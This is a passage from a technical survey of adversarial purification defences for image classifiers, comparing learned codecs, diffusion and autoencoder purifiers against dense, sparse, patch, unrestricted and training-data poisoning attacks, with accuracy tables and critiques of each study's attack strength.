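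The classifier learned from unpurified images, and purifying its inputs usually lowers clean accuracy overall. A purifier could in principle raise clean accuracy, because real classifiers fall short of the best possible one.

### Distortion and realism

*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes most modern learned codecs as VAEs with a quantiser between encoder and decoder. A learned probability model gives more common codes shorter bit strings. Training usually minimises the expected number of bits, called the rate, plus a multiple of the distortion.

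Distortion is the average difference between an image and its own reconstruction:

D = average of Δ(x, x̂),

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and Δ is a measure such as squared error. Realism compares two whole distributions:

R = −d(distribution of reconstructions, distribution of natural images),

where d is a measure of divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. R is zero when the two distributions match and negative otherwise.

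The two goals conflict in the earlier example of a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Mid-grey minimises the average squared error, at 0.25, but no natural image has grey there. Choosing black or white at random matches the natural distribution, but the choice is wrong half the time, with an error of 1, so the average squared error doubles to 0.5. Räber and colleagues cite a proof by Blau and Michaeli that this trade-off exists for any measure of distortion or divergence.

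A codec that aims for both goals minimises

loss = rate + λD − βR.

A larger λ penalises distortion more heavily, and a larger β rewards realism more. The rate matters little for a purifier because it decodes the image immediately and doesn't transmit the code.

Perfect realism is not enough to preserve accuracy, although Räber and colleagues suggest it would offer an ideal defence because every reconstruction would lie on the data manifold. A purifier that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would have perfect realism, but the classifier's accuracy would be no better than chance.

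### Image codecs in front of ImageNet classifiers

Räber and colleagues passed images through each of six codecs before classifying them with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). JPEG, Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion. HiFiC is a high-realism counterpart of Hyperprior. MRIC and CRDR each have a setting that adjusts realism from low to high.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with attacks at 8/255. The last column shows each codec's accuracy under the strongest of the attacks that take it into account.

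| Codec | Realism | ViT, clean | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, oblivious PGD | ResNet-50, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | low | 80.4% | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | high | 70.8% | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| JPEG | low | 74.8% | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | low | 68.2% | 60.0% | 57.6% | 5.0% |
| MRIC | low | – | 52.8% | 49.4% | 12.2% |
| MRIC | high | – | 63.1% | 57.4% | 21.1% |
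| CRDR | low | 52.2% | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR | high | 68.8% | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

In a related test without any codec, clean accuracy was 80.6%. Hyperprior therefore reduced clean accuracy very little, but it also left much of the perturbation in the image, since even an oblivious attack lowered accuracy to 27.2%. High-realism CRDR reduced clean accuracy by almost 19 points on the ResNet-50 and removed most of the oblivious attack's perturbation.

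Comparing Hyperprior with HiFiC does not isolate the effect of realism, because Hyperprior evidently preserves much more of the input. Räber and colleagues also used two sets of ResNet-50 weights, depending on the software, so small differences between codecs mean little. The adjustable codecs allow a better comparison. MRIC's decoder can vary realism at a fixed bit rate, so both settings should work from about the same amount of information. High realism still raised clean accuracy by ten points. Most of that difference probably comes from artefacts that the low-realism decoder introduced rather than from detail missing from the code.

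More realism consistently improved accuracy under attack for both MRIC and CRDR, and the best amount of distortion was higher when realism was high. Räber and colleagues suggest that heavy compression produces artefacts that can act like adversarial perturbations, and that realistic decoding reduces these artefacts.

### How much robustness realism adds

The earlier results for CRDR under longer PGD attacks came from its high-realism version. Räber and colleagues ran the same attacks on the low-realism version. Its clean accuracy on the 5,000 images was 46.14%, compared with 62.02% for the high-realism version. The table shows accuracy under attack.

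| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The benefit of realism shrinks as the attacker uses more steps. At 4/255, it falls from 19.9 points after 10 steps to 11.5 after 400. At 8/255, it falls from 15.8 points to 4.9, and accuracy with high realism is still dropping by about a point each time the number of steps doubles. Most of the white-box results in the larger comparison used only 10 steps, so they overstate how robust the high-realism codecs are.

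Higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of the remaining benefit. A system that labels more clean images correctly has more correct answers to preserve, but high realism also preserved a larger share of them. At 4/255, the system still labelled 31% of the originally correct images correctly under the 400-step attack with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism.

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions avoid unnatural artefacts and that the invented detail obscures adversarial noise. The oblivious results offer little support for the claim about noise. At 8/255, the oblivious attack lowered accuracy by 1.9 points with low-realism CRDR and by 4.4 with high-realism CRDR, so high realism did not remove more of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that the classifier is more confident on images that resemble its training data, so an attacker has to change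 them further. The robustness would then be genuine but would depend on the classifier as much as on the codec.

Attacks on the high-realism version changed the generated texture, particularly around object edges, but the reconstructions still looked realistic. A realistic reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the purifier has removed the attack.

### Does gradient masking explain the result?

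Hyperprior, which failed the random-gradient test, shows how misleading a white-box test can be. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 behind it kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD, slightly more than on clean images. The oblivious attack reduced accuracy to 48.76%, and when a trained substitute network supplied the gradients, accuracy fell to 0.98%. The codec did little to block the perturbations.

CRDR's gradients are much more useful to an attacker. At 4/255, a 100-step attack reduced the high-realism version's accuracy to 20.8% with the true gradients and to 47.6% with a substitute's gradients. The main comparison does not show this difference because the white-box attack ran for only 10 steps and the substitute attack for 100. The same mismatch weakens the earlier evidence of masking in ELIC, where the substitute attack may have done better because it ran for longer.

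Another test does suggest that realism hides some of the gradient. Räber and colleagues attacked high-realism CRDR at 8/255 using gradients from copies at other realism settings. Accuracy was 24.3% under attack with its own gradients and 21.2% with those from a less realistic copy. Low-realism CRDR was most vulnerable to its own gradients. These results conflict with their claim that raising the realism does not increase masking. But the effect is only about three points, so it explains little of the gap between the two versions.

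Compressing an image repeatedly can hide the gradient more effectively. After 50 rounds of JPEG, clean accuracy was 69.9%, and PGD with gradients computed through all 50 rounds at 8/255 reduced it only to 67.9%. PGD with gradients computed through a single round reduced the same defence's accuracy to 7.1%. Repeated CRDR showed the same pattern more weakly, and Räber and colleagues concede that some gradient masking remains in CRDR.

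In their results, realism has a real but modest benefit. High-realism CRDR still mislabels about four in five images under a long attack at 4/255, and more than nine in ten at 8/255.

### Classifiers that are already robust

In the RobustBench test, CRDR at high quality and high realism lowered the clean accuracy of the eleven robust classifiers by 1.4 to 2.7 points and their accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 5.1 to 7.8 points. If the codec removed perturbations that every classifier is sensitive to, it should have helped adversarially trained classifiers too.

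Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard features that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers may have adapted too closely to images with either no noise or exactly the kind of noise that PGD produces. A third possible explanation, based on the flat-manifold example, is that adversarial training has already made the classifier insensitive to directions in which clean images do not vary. The codec would then have little left to remove, but its own errors would still reduce accuracy.

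### Attacks on the codec itself

An attacker can also make a codec reconstruct an image badly without targeting a classifier. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) ran six white-box attacks on JPEG AI, the first international standard for end-to-end neural image compression, and on other neural codecs. JPEG AI resisted the attacks relatively well, and version 6.1 did better than version 5.1, but both remained vulnerable. Perturbations made for one version also damaged reconstructions in other versions, so an upgrade would not reliably stop an existing attack.

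Kovalev and colleagues found that a diffusion-based codec was the least robust. Räber and colleagues describe diffusion codecs as the most realistic type but left them out because testing them would have taken too many resources. Kovalev's result concerns image quality rather than classification and involves only one diffusion codec, but it gives some reason to doubt that making codecs more realistic will keep making them harder to attack.

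In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, Liang, Pun and Lin (2026) measured how much codecs can enlarge a perturbation. After 400 steps of PGD at 16/255, the reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of only 9.9 decibels. That is a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel value.

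An attacker can perturb an image so that the classifier labels it correctly but mislabels a codec's reconstruction of it. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this attack reduced average accuracy on the codecs' reconstructions to 0.4%. A codec used as a purifier can therefore cause errors on images that the classifier alone would have labelled correctly.

The defence adjusts each image before compression. It adds slight random noise, computes which changes would bring the reconstruction closer to the submitted image at a lower bit rate, and takes one large step in that direction. For attacks on a classifier, the calculation also includes the classifier's loss. This raised accuracy from 0.4% to 28.1% under BPDA. Against attacks on image quality at 16/255, the defence raised the signal-to-noise ratio to about 25 decibels.

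The defence works because the codec's owner has the submitted image and can check the reconstruction against it, so it works well for images that are harmless before compression. It helps a purifier much less against ordinary adversarial examples, because the submitted image already contains the perturbation that fools the classifier, and a more faithful reconstruction would preserve it.

Liang and colleagues argue that the improvement is genuine because refinement never has to increase the codec's loss on an image. This guarantee doesn't rule out a high loss, and it concerns the submitted image rather than its true class. Their strongest attack had more complete gradients than BPDA but was slightly less effective against image quality, so a better attack may exist.

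### Purifiers on web pages and photographs of text

ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, so a purifier can lose a lot of detail without changing the label. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on images in which the answer depends on something small. In one task, the model had to choose a named product from five photographs on a web-shop page. In the other, TextVQA, it answered questions about photographs that contain text.

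The purifiers were pixel-space diffusion models, so the results are only indirect evidence about latent-space purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise to the regions that attract most of the model's attention. SSNI chooses a noise level for each input, and DiffCAP uses image embeddings to decide when to stop adding noise. The diffusion model accepts images of 256×256 pixels, so Lin and his co-authors either shrank the whole input to that size or divided the full-resolution input into overlapping tiles.

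The table shows the clean cost, which is the number of percentage points of accuracy that each purifier lost on clean inputs.

| Purifier | TextVQA | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps, whole image shrunk | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| DC, 200 steps, full-resolution tiles | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| DC, four steps, full-resolution tiles | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| SSNI, full-resolution tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DiffCAP, full-resolution tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 |

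The negative figure for DiffCAP is within sampling error of zero. The two tiled versions of DC look further apart on TextVQA than they are, because the evaluation combined their random outputs differently. The 200-step version averaged the scores from four purified copies of each image, while the four-step version took the most common answer from 20 copies. When both averaged four copies, each lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Different copies evidently garble different words, so voting over many copies recovers some of the lost accuracy.

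### Why small text suffers

Shrinking an image before purification can erase small text. Reducing a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide thins a two-pixel letter stroke to half a pixel, so it blends into the background. A dog that fills half the photograph is still easy to recognise at that size.

Full resolution preserves the strokes, but the purifier can still redraw them wrongly and produce a sharp, plausible character that is not the original one. Small changes matter more here than in a dog's fur, because a short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. The diffusion model in these tests was trained on ImageNet photographs, so it probably got little training in generating legible text.

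Lin and colleagues also found that, on TextVQA, purifying only the tiles that contained text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image, while purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss. Attacks of equal length succeeded on 50% of images when they could change only the text strokes, and on 5% when they could change only an equal area elsewhere. A purifier therefore cannot preserve accuracy by skipping the text, because an attacker would put the perturbation there.

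### Comparison with cheap transformations

For the web-shop attacks, Lin and his co-authors perturbed the photograph of one wrong product to make the model choose it. The changes, limited to 64/255, were visible, but two people could still identify the products. Some perturbations were also designed to survive the compression and resizing common online. The table compares DC with two simple transformations that reduce clean accuracy by a similar amount, and with a plain diffusion purifier that adds the same amount of noise everywhere. The adaptive attack computes gradients through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG.

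| Defence | Clean cost, points | Accuracy, oblivious attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the attention region | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Plain diffusion purifier | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |

Stronger JPEG compression helped, but at quality 10 it kept only 68.3% accuracy under the oblivious attack and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points. JPEG's results also depended on which compression qualities the attacker had prepared for. On TextVQA at 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1%.

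Adding more noise in the plain diffusion purifier first raised accuracy under the oblivious attack, then lowered it. Accuracy rose from 51.7% at a noise level of 0.1 of the diffusion process to 85.0% at 0.2 and 88.3% at 0.3, then fell to 81.7% at 0.4. The loss in clean accuracy grew from 1.0 point at 0.1 to 4.0 points at 0.2 and 15.5 points at 0.4. Too much noise evidently removes product detail that the model needs even when the perturbation is gone.

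SSNI, which chooses the noise level separately for each image, did not improve this trade-off. It kept 56.7% accuracy under the oblivious attack, while a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%. The visible perturbations barely changed SSNI's estimate of how much noise to add.

Lin and his co-authors acknowledge that the diffusion purifiers' accuracy figures under adaptive attack are upper bounds. When they ran the attack on the plain purifier for three times as many iterations and added a restart, the purifier's accuracy on 20 pages fell from 95% to 80%. In another check, on ten pages, DC and the plain purifier still had 30% and 35% accuracy at a budget of 128/255. Random guessing would give 20%, and an attack that reliably steered the model to the wrong product would bring accuracy close to zero.

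## Which kinds of perturbation are removed

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel slightly. An attacker can also change a few pixels a lot, cover part of the image, blur or bend it, or use a generative model to generate a new image that the classifier mislabels. A purifier that removes one kind of change may not remove another.

### Dense perturbations

Latent purifiers work best against dense perturbations with a small L∞ or L2 budget, because a short code can hold little of such a pattern and rounding can remove small shifts in the code. The perturbation survives purification if the attacker designs it to move the code in a direction that affects the classifier's output.

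Tests with oblivious attacks rarely reveal this weakness. One autoencoder, trained to turn attacked images into clean ones, won a public competition after performing well against more than 100 such attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports that PGD on the autoencoder and classifier together reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) also reports that accuracy on an autoencoder's direct output dropped drastically once the attack took the autoencoder into account.

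### Sparse perturbations and the L1 attack on MagNet

Even an oblivious attack can defeat an autoencoder if it changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked MagNet, the combination of an autoencoder and detectors. They computed every perturbation on the bare classifier, using the elastic-net attack (EAD), which minimises

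c · (classifier loss) + ‖δ‖₂² + β · ‖δ‖₁.

With β = 0, this is the C&W attack. A positive β favours sparse perturbations. After each gradient step, the attack shrinks every pixel's total change by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero. If β is 0.1, a change of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and a change of 0.04 disappears.

Both attacks also have a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class has to win. A larger margin makes the attack more likely to work against an unknown defence, but it requires a larger perturbation. Lu and colleagues tried many margins on 1,000 images per dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the image passed the detectors and the system still mislabelled it. The table gives the highest success rates. The wider autoencoders have 256 filters per layer instead of three.

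| Version of MagNet | C&W (L2) | EAD (L1 and L2) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 10% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, two more detectors | under 4% | 55.6% |
| MNIST, wider autoencoders | – | 94.3% |
| MNIST, both changes | – | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, default | 52% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wider autoencoders | – | 93.7% |

EAD's perturbations were also larger in L2, at about 2.8 on MNIST compared with 1.5 for C&W, but size alone does not explain the difference. C&W perturbations also grow with the margin, but the detectors then reject more of them, and MagNet withstood about 90% or more of them on MNIST at every margin. The paper's L1 distances on MNIST don't help explain the difference, because several are smaller than the L2 distances for the same attack, which is mathematically impossible.

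Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original results and trained their own copy. Their copy stopped only 48% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10, compared with the 93.7% Meng had reported, so the original may also have resisted EAD somewhat better than the copy did.

The attack exposes a likely problem with training a filter on dense noise, as Meng did for CIFAR-10. Suppose the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. A pixel that differs by 0.02 from the value expected from its surroundings is probably noisy, so the autoencoder learns to correct it. Noise almost never produces a difference of 0.5, which is 25 standard deviations, so the autoencoder learns to keep such differences as real detail, like a highlight or an edge. A sparse attack makes this kind of change. Consistent with this explanation, the wider autoencoders reproduced images better and let more EAD examples through.

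Lu and colleagues also retrained the autoencoders to minimise absolute instead of squared error, but EAD attacks still succeeded. The new objective changes how training measures errors, but it does not add sparse perturbations for the network to learn to remove.

A purifier with a much shorter code should discard more isolated specks, but rounding the code helps less against specks than against dense noise. Suppose a quantised purifier divides a 32×32 image into an 8×8 grid, with one token per square. An L2 budget of 1.74 spread evenly over the 64 squares gives each square a perturbation of length 0.22. An attacker who puts the whole budget into one square can shift that square's code about eight times as far before rounding.

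A purifier that searches near the input is limited by its search radius. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a candidate image, removes the noise with a score-based model, and searches for the candidate that changes least. The search stays within a fixed L2 distance of the input, so it can reach the clean image only if the perturbation's L2 norm is smaller than that distance, whether the perturbation is sparse or dense. The paper covers L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. It also fixes the purifier's random draws and gives them to the attacker, so attacks don't need EOT.

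### Patches, blur and distortion

Some changes that a person barely notices are large as additive perturbations. If a 32×32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the border one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, which changes 96 colour values from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, more than five times what a budget of 8/255 allows. As noted earlier, several classes may contain plausible reconstructions at that distance.

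Compression offers little protection against patches, blur and geometric distortion. A patch is a large, coherent shape, so the encoder is likely to store it along with the rest of the picture. Blur removes detail, and many autoencoders reproduce blurred pictures easily. A GAN generator trained on sharp pictures may remove blur, but it may not recover the original, because several sharp pictures can match the same blurred input. In a distorted picture, each small region can still look natural, so the decoder may well reproduce the bent shape.

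NAPPure, the purifier by Nan and colleagues, estimates the distortion together with the clean image. Let T(x, θ) be the result of applying a distortion with parameters θ to an image x. For blur, θ holds the weights of the blurring filter. For geometric distortion, it says how far each pixel moves, and for a patch it gives the pattern, position and size. NAPPure searches for the x and θ that minimise

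(denoising error of x) + λ₁ · (size of the distortion) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − T(x, θ)‖².

NAPPure computes the denoising error by adding noise to x, removing it with a diffusion model and measuring how much the result differs from x. A low error suggests a natural image. The last term requires the distorted estimate to match the submitted image x_adv. The search starts with x equal to x_adv and no distortion, then updates x and θ in turn, usually 500 times. For a blurred road sign, it looks for a natural image that would match the input after blurring, rather than one already close to the input.

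Ordinary purification is a special case of this method. If T adds θ to the image and θ can take any value, setting θ = x_adv − x makes any x match the input exactly. The last term then has no effect, and if the size of θ is not penalised, the search only makes x more natural.

Nan and colleagues tested 512 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of small photographs of 43 types of traffic sign. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the patch covered 7×7 pixels, about 5% of the image, and the blurring filter was 5×5. Pixels could move by up to 1.2 positions on GTSRB and 3 on CIFAR-10. The additive attacks had budgets of 24/255 on GTSRB, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Adversarial training used the same type of perturbation as the test. The table gives accuracy under attack.

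| Dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DiffPure | NAPPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, blur | 57.4% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 86.9% |
| GTSRB, patch | 13.7% | 19.9% | 46.3% | 74.2% |
| GTSRB, distortion | 1.6% | 19.7% | 21.9% | 51.4% |
| GTSRB, additive | 3.1% | 47.9% | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 9.6% | 20.1% | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 10.7% | 76.4% | 69.7% | 76.8% |
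| CIFAR-10, distortion | 0.0% | 14.3% | 23.1% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, additive | 0.0% | 35.4% | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, blur | 11.3% | – | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet, patch | 7.8% | – | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet, distortion | 0.0% | – | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet, additive | 0.0% | – | 46.9% | 60.2% |

NAPPure averaged 70.8% accuracy across blur, patches and distortion on GTSRB, compared with 43.2% for DiffPure and 33.8% for adversarial training. Its advantage was smaller on other datasets. On ImageNet, it beat DiffPure under blur by less than a point, well within sampling error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training handled patches as well as NAPPure did.

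A purifier that only raises the image's likelihood left accuracy under the GTSRB patch attack at 13.7%, the same as with no defence. Making the whole image more natural evidently did not remove the patch.

NAPPure needs the type of perturbation to be specified in advance. A version that combines all four types had an accuracy on GTSRB of 76.2% under blur, 57.2% under patches and 37.4% under distortion, which is lower than with the correct type specified but still well above DiffPure. When the attack applied all four types at once, each in a weaker form, this version's accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 30.0% for DiffPure. The patch results may overstate how well the method works, because every test patch was in the centre of the image, where NAPPure starts its search.

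In validation tests with distorted traffic signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% depending on how λ₁ and λ₂ balanced the terms. As with Defense-GAN, a longer search can also reduce accuracy. Accuracy against patches on GTSRB fell from 74.2% after 500 updates to 60.7% after 1,000.

Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but their stated attack objective includes only the classifier. Their additive results also suggest a weak attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they measured 79.1% accuracy for DiffPure, while Du and colleagues measured 42.8% with exact gradients. The two tests used different diffusion models, but the gap is large enough to treat NAPPure's figures as results against an oblivious attacker. An attacker who knew about NAPPure could look for an image with two plausible explanations and steer NAPPure's search towards the wrong one.

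Defense-GAN could use the same idea by searching for the code z and the distortion θ that together minimise ‖T(G(z), θ) − x_adv‖². The smaller search space might help, but several combinations of picture and distortion could still match the input.

### Pictures drawn by a generative model

Unrestricted adversarial examples need no original photograph and have no perturbation budget. The attacker uses a generative model to produce an image of a chosen class and steers it towards one that the classifier mislabels. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a related attack that runs PGD but uses a diffusion model after every step to pull the perturbation back towards natural images.

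Like the on-manifold letters and digits described earlier, adversarial images made with a generator leave a purifier little to correct. The purifier is more likely to remove the attack if its own generator differs from the attacker's, because it may then redraw the details that fool the classifier.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, first blur the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. They then restore the detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution images and fine-tuned to undo this particular blur. Neither purification step uses gradients.

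The defence was tested on two unrestricted attacks, AdvDiff and DiffAttack. AdvDiff steers a diffusion model while it generates an image. DiffAttack starts from the latent code of a real photograph, so the images it produces are closer to those made by ordinary perturbations. It is a different method from the DiffAttack used against diffusion purifiers in the MEFA comparison. The table gives accuracy under attack.

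| Attack and dataset | DiffPure | Best other purifier compared | Blur and sharpen | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 26.7% | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| AdvDiff, ImageNet | 24.8% | 26.7% | 42.2% | 43.1% |
| DiffAttack, ImageNet | 59.2% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 66.4% |

On pictures generated without adversarial steering, DiffPure had 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.5% on ImageNet, so AdvDiff caused a steep drop. Dai and colleagues explain that these purifiers use the same kind of diffusion model as the attack and so cannot detect its steering as abnormal. Their own method does better but still fails on more than half of the AdvDiff pictures, and they acknowledge that it is weaker against unrestricted examples than against perturbations.

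These accuracies are reliable only if each picture still shows the class that the attacker told the generator to draw. Steering may make some pictures ambiguous, in which case the classifier's answer could be reasonable.

The unrestricted attacks appear to target only the classifier. For ordinary perturbations, Dai and colleagues also ran attacks they call adaptive, but their blurring code blocks the gradient, so the attacker received gradients only from the diffusion model. They present this as a strength, but it is gradient masking. The blur averages neighbouring pixels, which is a linear operation, so an attacker could write a differentiable copy in a few lines.

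They also found that oblivious attacks can be fragile. Converting AutoAttack's ImageNet examples back to whole-number pixel values, with the usual normalisation, alone restored about 38% accuracy. Many of the examples were evidently only just across the decision boundary, so a defence can stop them without removing much of the perturbation.

### Perturbations planted in training data

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training images rather than the image to be classified. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantised autoencoder to clean the training set before a classifier learns from it. The autoencoder turns each CIFAR-10 image into an 8×8 grid of tokens from a codebook of 512 entries. A GAN-style discriminator helps the decoder produce sharp images.

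PureVQ-GAN was tested against three attacks that each perturb 1% of the training images without changing the labels. Gradient matching alters the images so that training on them pushes the classifier towards mislabelling one chosen target. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images in the classifier's feature space. Narcissus plants a pattern that later triggers the wrong label in any image containing it. PureVQ-GAN also purifies test images, so it can remove that trigger. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the classifier's clean accuracy.

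| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46.0% / 89.8% |
| JPEG | 0.0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0.0% / 90.4% |
| Diffusion purifier | 0.0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0.0% / 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0.0% / 91.4% |

PureVQ-GAN stopped two attacks completely and kept clean accuracy between 91% and 95%. JPEG compression stopped the same two attacks and was nearly as good against Narcissus, so the learned codebook's main benefit over JPEG was clean accuracy that was one to three percentage points higher. Even a codebook of 64 entries reduced poison success to almost zero. Removing the discriminator left the defence strong but made the images blurry and the classifier less accurate.

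Branch and colleagues report a puzzling peak signal-to-noise ratio of above 40 decibels, which means a typical error below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they compared the output with the poisoned input, most of an 8/255 perturbation would remain. If they compared it with the clean original, 64 tokens, or 576 bits, would be remarkably little data to encode an image so accurately.

Branch and colleagues claim that attackers "cannot bypass" the quantised code, but they describe no test with a poisoner who knew about it. All three attacks come from earlier papers, so this is the poisoning equivalent of an oblivious test. An informed poisoner could train a similar autoencoder and optimise the poison through it, as Carlini and Wagner did with their substitute autoencoders for MagNet. This would be harder than attacking MagNet, because the poison must survive both the filter and the classifier's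 training. But the defender trained PureVQ-GAN on the poisoned dataset, so the poisoner may be able to influence the filter too.

Some people protect their own pictures by adding small perturbations that make a dataset nearly useless for training. A purifier that removes the perturbations from these "unlearnable examples" defeats the protection. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, found that a VAE with a limited KL term removes these perturbations more effectively than JPEG compression at the same image quality. If the limit is too tight, the VAE also discards useful features and accuracy falls.

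They explain this with a calculation for one latent feature in a two-class problem. Let r be half the distance between the class averages, divided by the spread within each class. The feature's KL cost is at most

½ ln(1 + r²),

and at most ln 2, or 0.69, below that. With r = 1, the cost is at most 0.35 nats, while with r = 10 it is between 1.6 and 2.3. An effective poison separates the classes cleanly, which gives it a high r and makes it expensive to keep in the code. By the same reasoning, a poisoner who knew about the VAE might choose a weaker pattern that is more likely to survive.

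The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that uses the class labels to estimate the perturbation, and then subtracts this estimate. Classifiers trained on the purified images reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 84% and 64% for the best earlier methods. The poisons in the comparison with JPEG date from 2021 and 2022, so their designers could not have taken D-VAE into account.

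### Tests by perturbation type and purifier family

The table shows the strongest kind of test found for each combination. "Adaptive" describes the attack, not whether the purifier withstood it. The adaptive test of unrestricted examples is the two-code attack by Jalal and colleagues, which does not require either picture to be near a real image.

| Perturbation | GAN search | Autoencoder | VAE | Quantised code | Pixel-space diffusion |
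|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (L∞, L2) | adaptive | adaptive | adaptive | adaptive | adaptive |
| Sparse (L1, L0) | no test found | oblivious | no test found | no test found | adaptive |
| Patches | no test found | no test found | no test found | no test found | oblivious |
| Blur and distortion | no test found | no test found | no test found | no test found | oblivious |
| Unrestricted examples | adaptive | no test found | no test found | no test found | oblivious |
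| Poisoned training data | no test found | no test found | oblivious | oblivious | oblivious |

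## Inference time, and the comparison with diffusion purifiers

A purifier runs on every image the classifier receives, including the many clean ones. Its running time depends mostly on how many times it runs a neural network and how many of those runs have to wait for an earlier one to finish.

### A cost model

One forward pass through a network counts as one unit, assuming for now that every encoder, decoder, generator and denoiser is the same size. A backward pass that computes gradients for the latent code but not for the network's weights adds roughly one more unit. The table compares four kinds of purifier in these units, with C = 10 classes for PuVAE, L = 200 steps and R = 20 restarts for the latent search, and T = 100 denoising steps for the diffusion purifier.

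| Purifier | Formula | Total passes | Passes that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PuVAE, one reconstruction per class | 2C | 20 | 2 |
| Latent search (Defense-GAN) | 2LR | 8,000 | 400 |
| Diffusion | T | 100 | 100 |

The restarts of a latent search are independent, so a graphics processor with enough capacity can run them in parallel. The steps within each restart must run in sequence, because each starts from the code the previous step produced. The number of sequential passes, given in the last column, therefore limits how quickly a single image can be purified, while the total number of passes determines how many images a busy server can handle. Samangouei and colleagues used ten restarts in their main tests of Defense-GAN, which halves the total but leaves 400 passes in sequence.

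A diffusion model for photographs is much larger than a generator for handwritten digits. If one pass through the diffusion model takes as much compute as 100 passes through the small generator, the diffusion purifier needs more compute than the search. Some diffusion solvers also run the network twice per step. PuVAE's compute grows with the number of classes, so it would need 2,000 passes per image for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

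### Measured times for latent-space purifiers

Hwang and colleagues timed PuVAE and Defense-GAN on 128 MNIST digits, using one TITAN V graphics card and the same L and R as in the table. PuVAE took 0.114 seconds and Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds, about 130 times as long. The cost model predicts a larger gap, with Defense-GAN doing 400 times as much work in a sequence 200 times as long. The measured gap may be smaller because the networks differ in size and because fixed overheads probably make up more of PuVAE's much shorter run.

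They also limited each defence to one second. On one MNIST classifier, this lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, to between 69% and 74% over four attacks. PuVAE finished well within the limit, and its accuracy stayed at 81% to 92%. All of these attacks were oblivious, so the comparison shows only how much accuracy is lost when the search is cut short.

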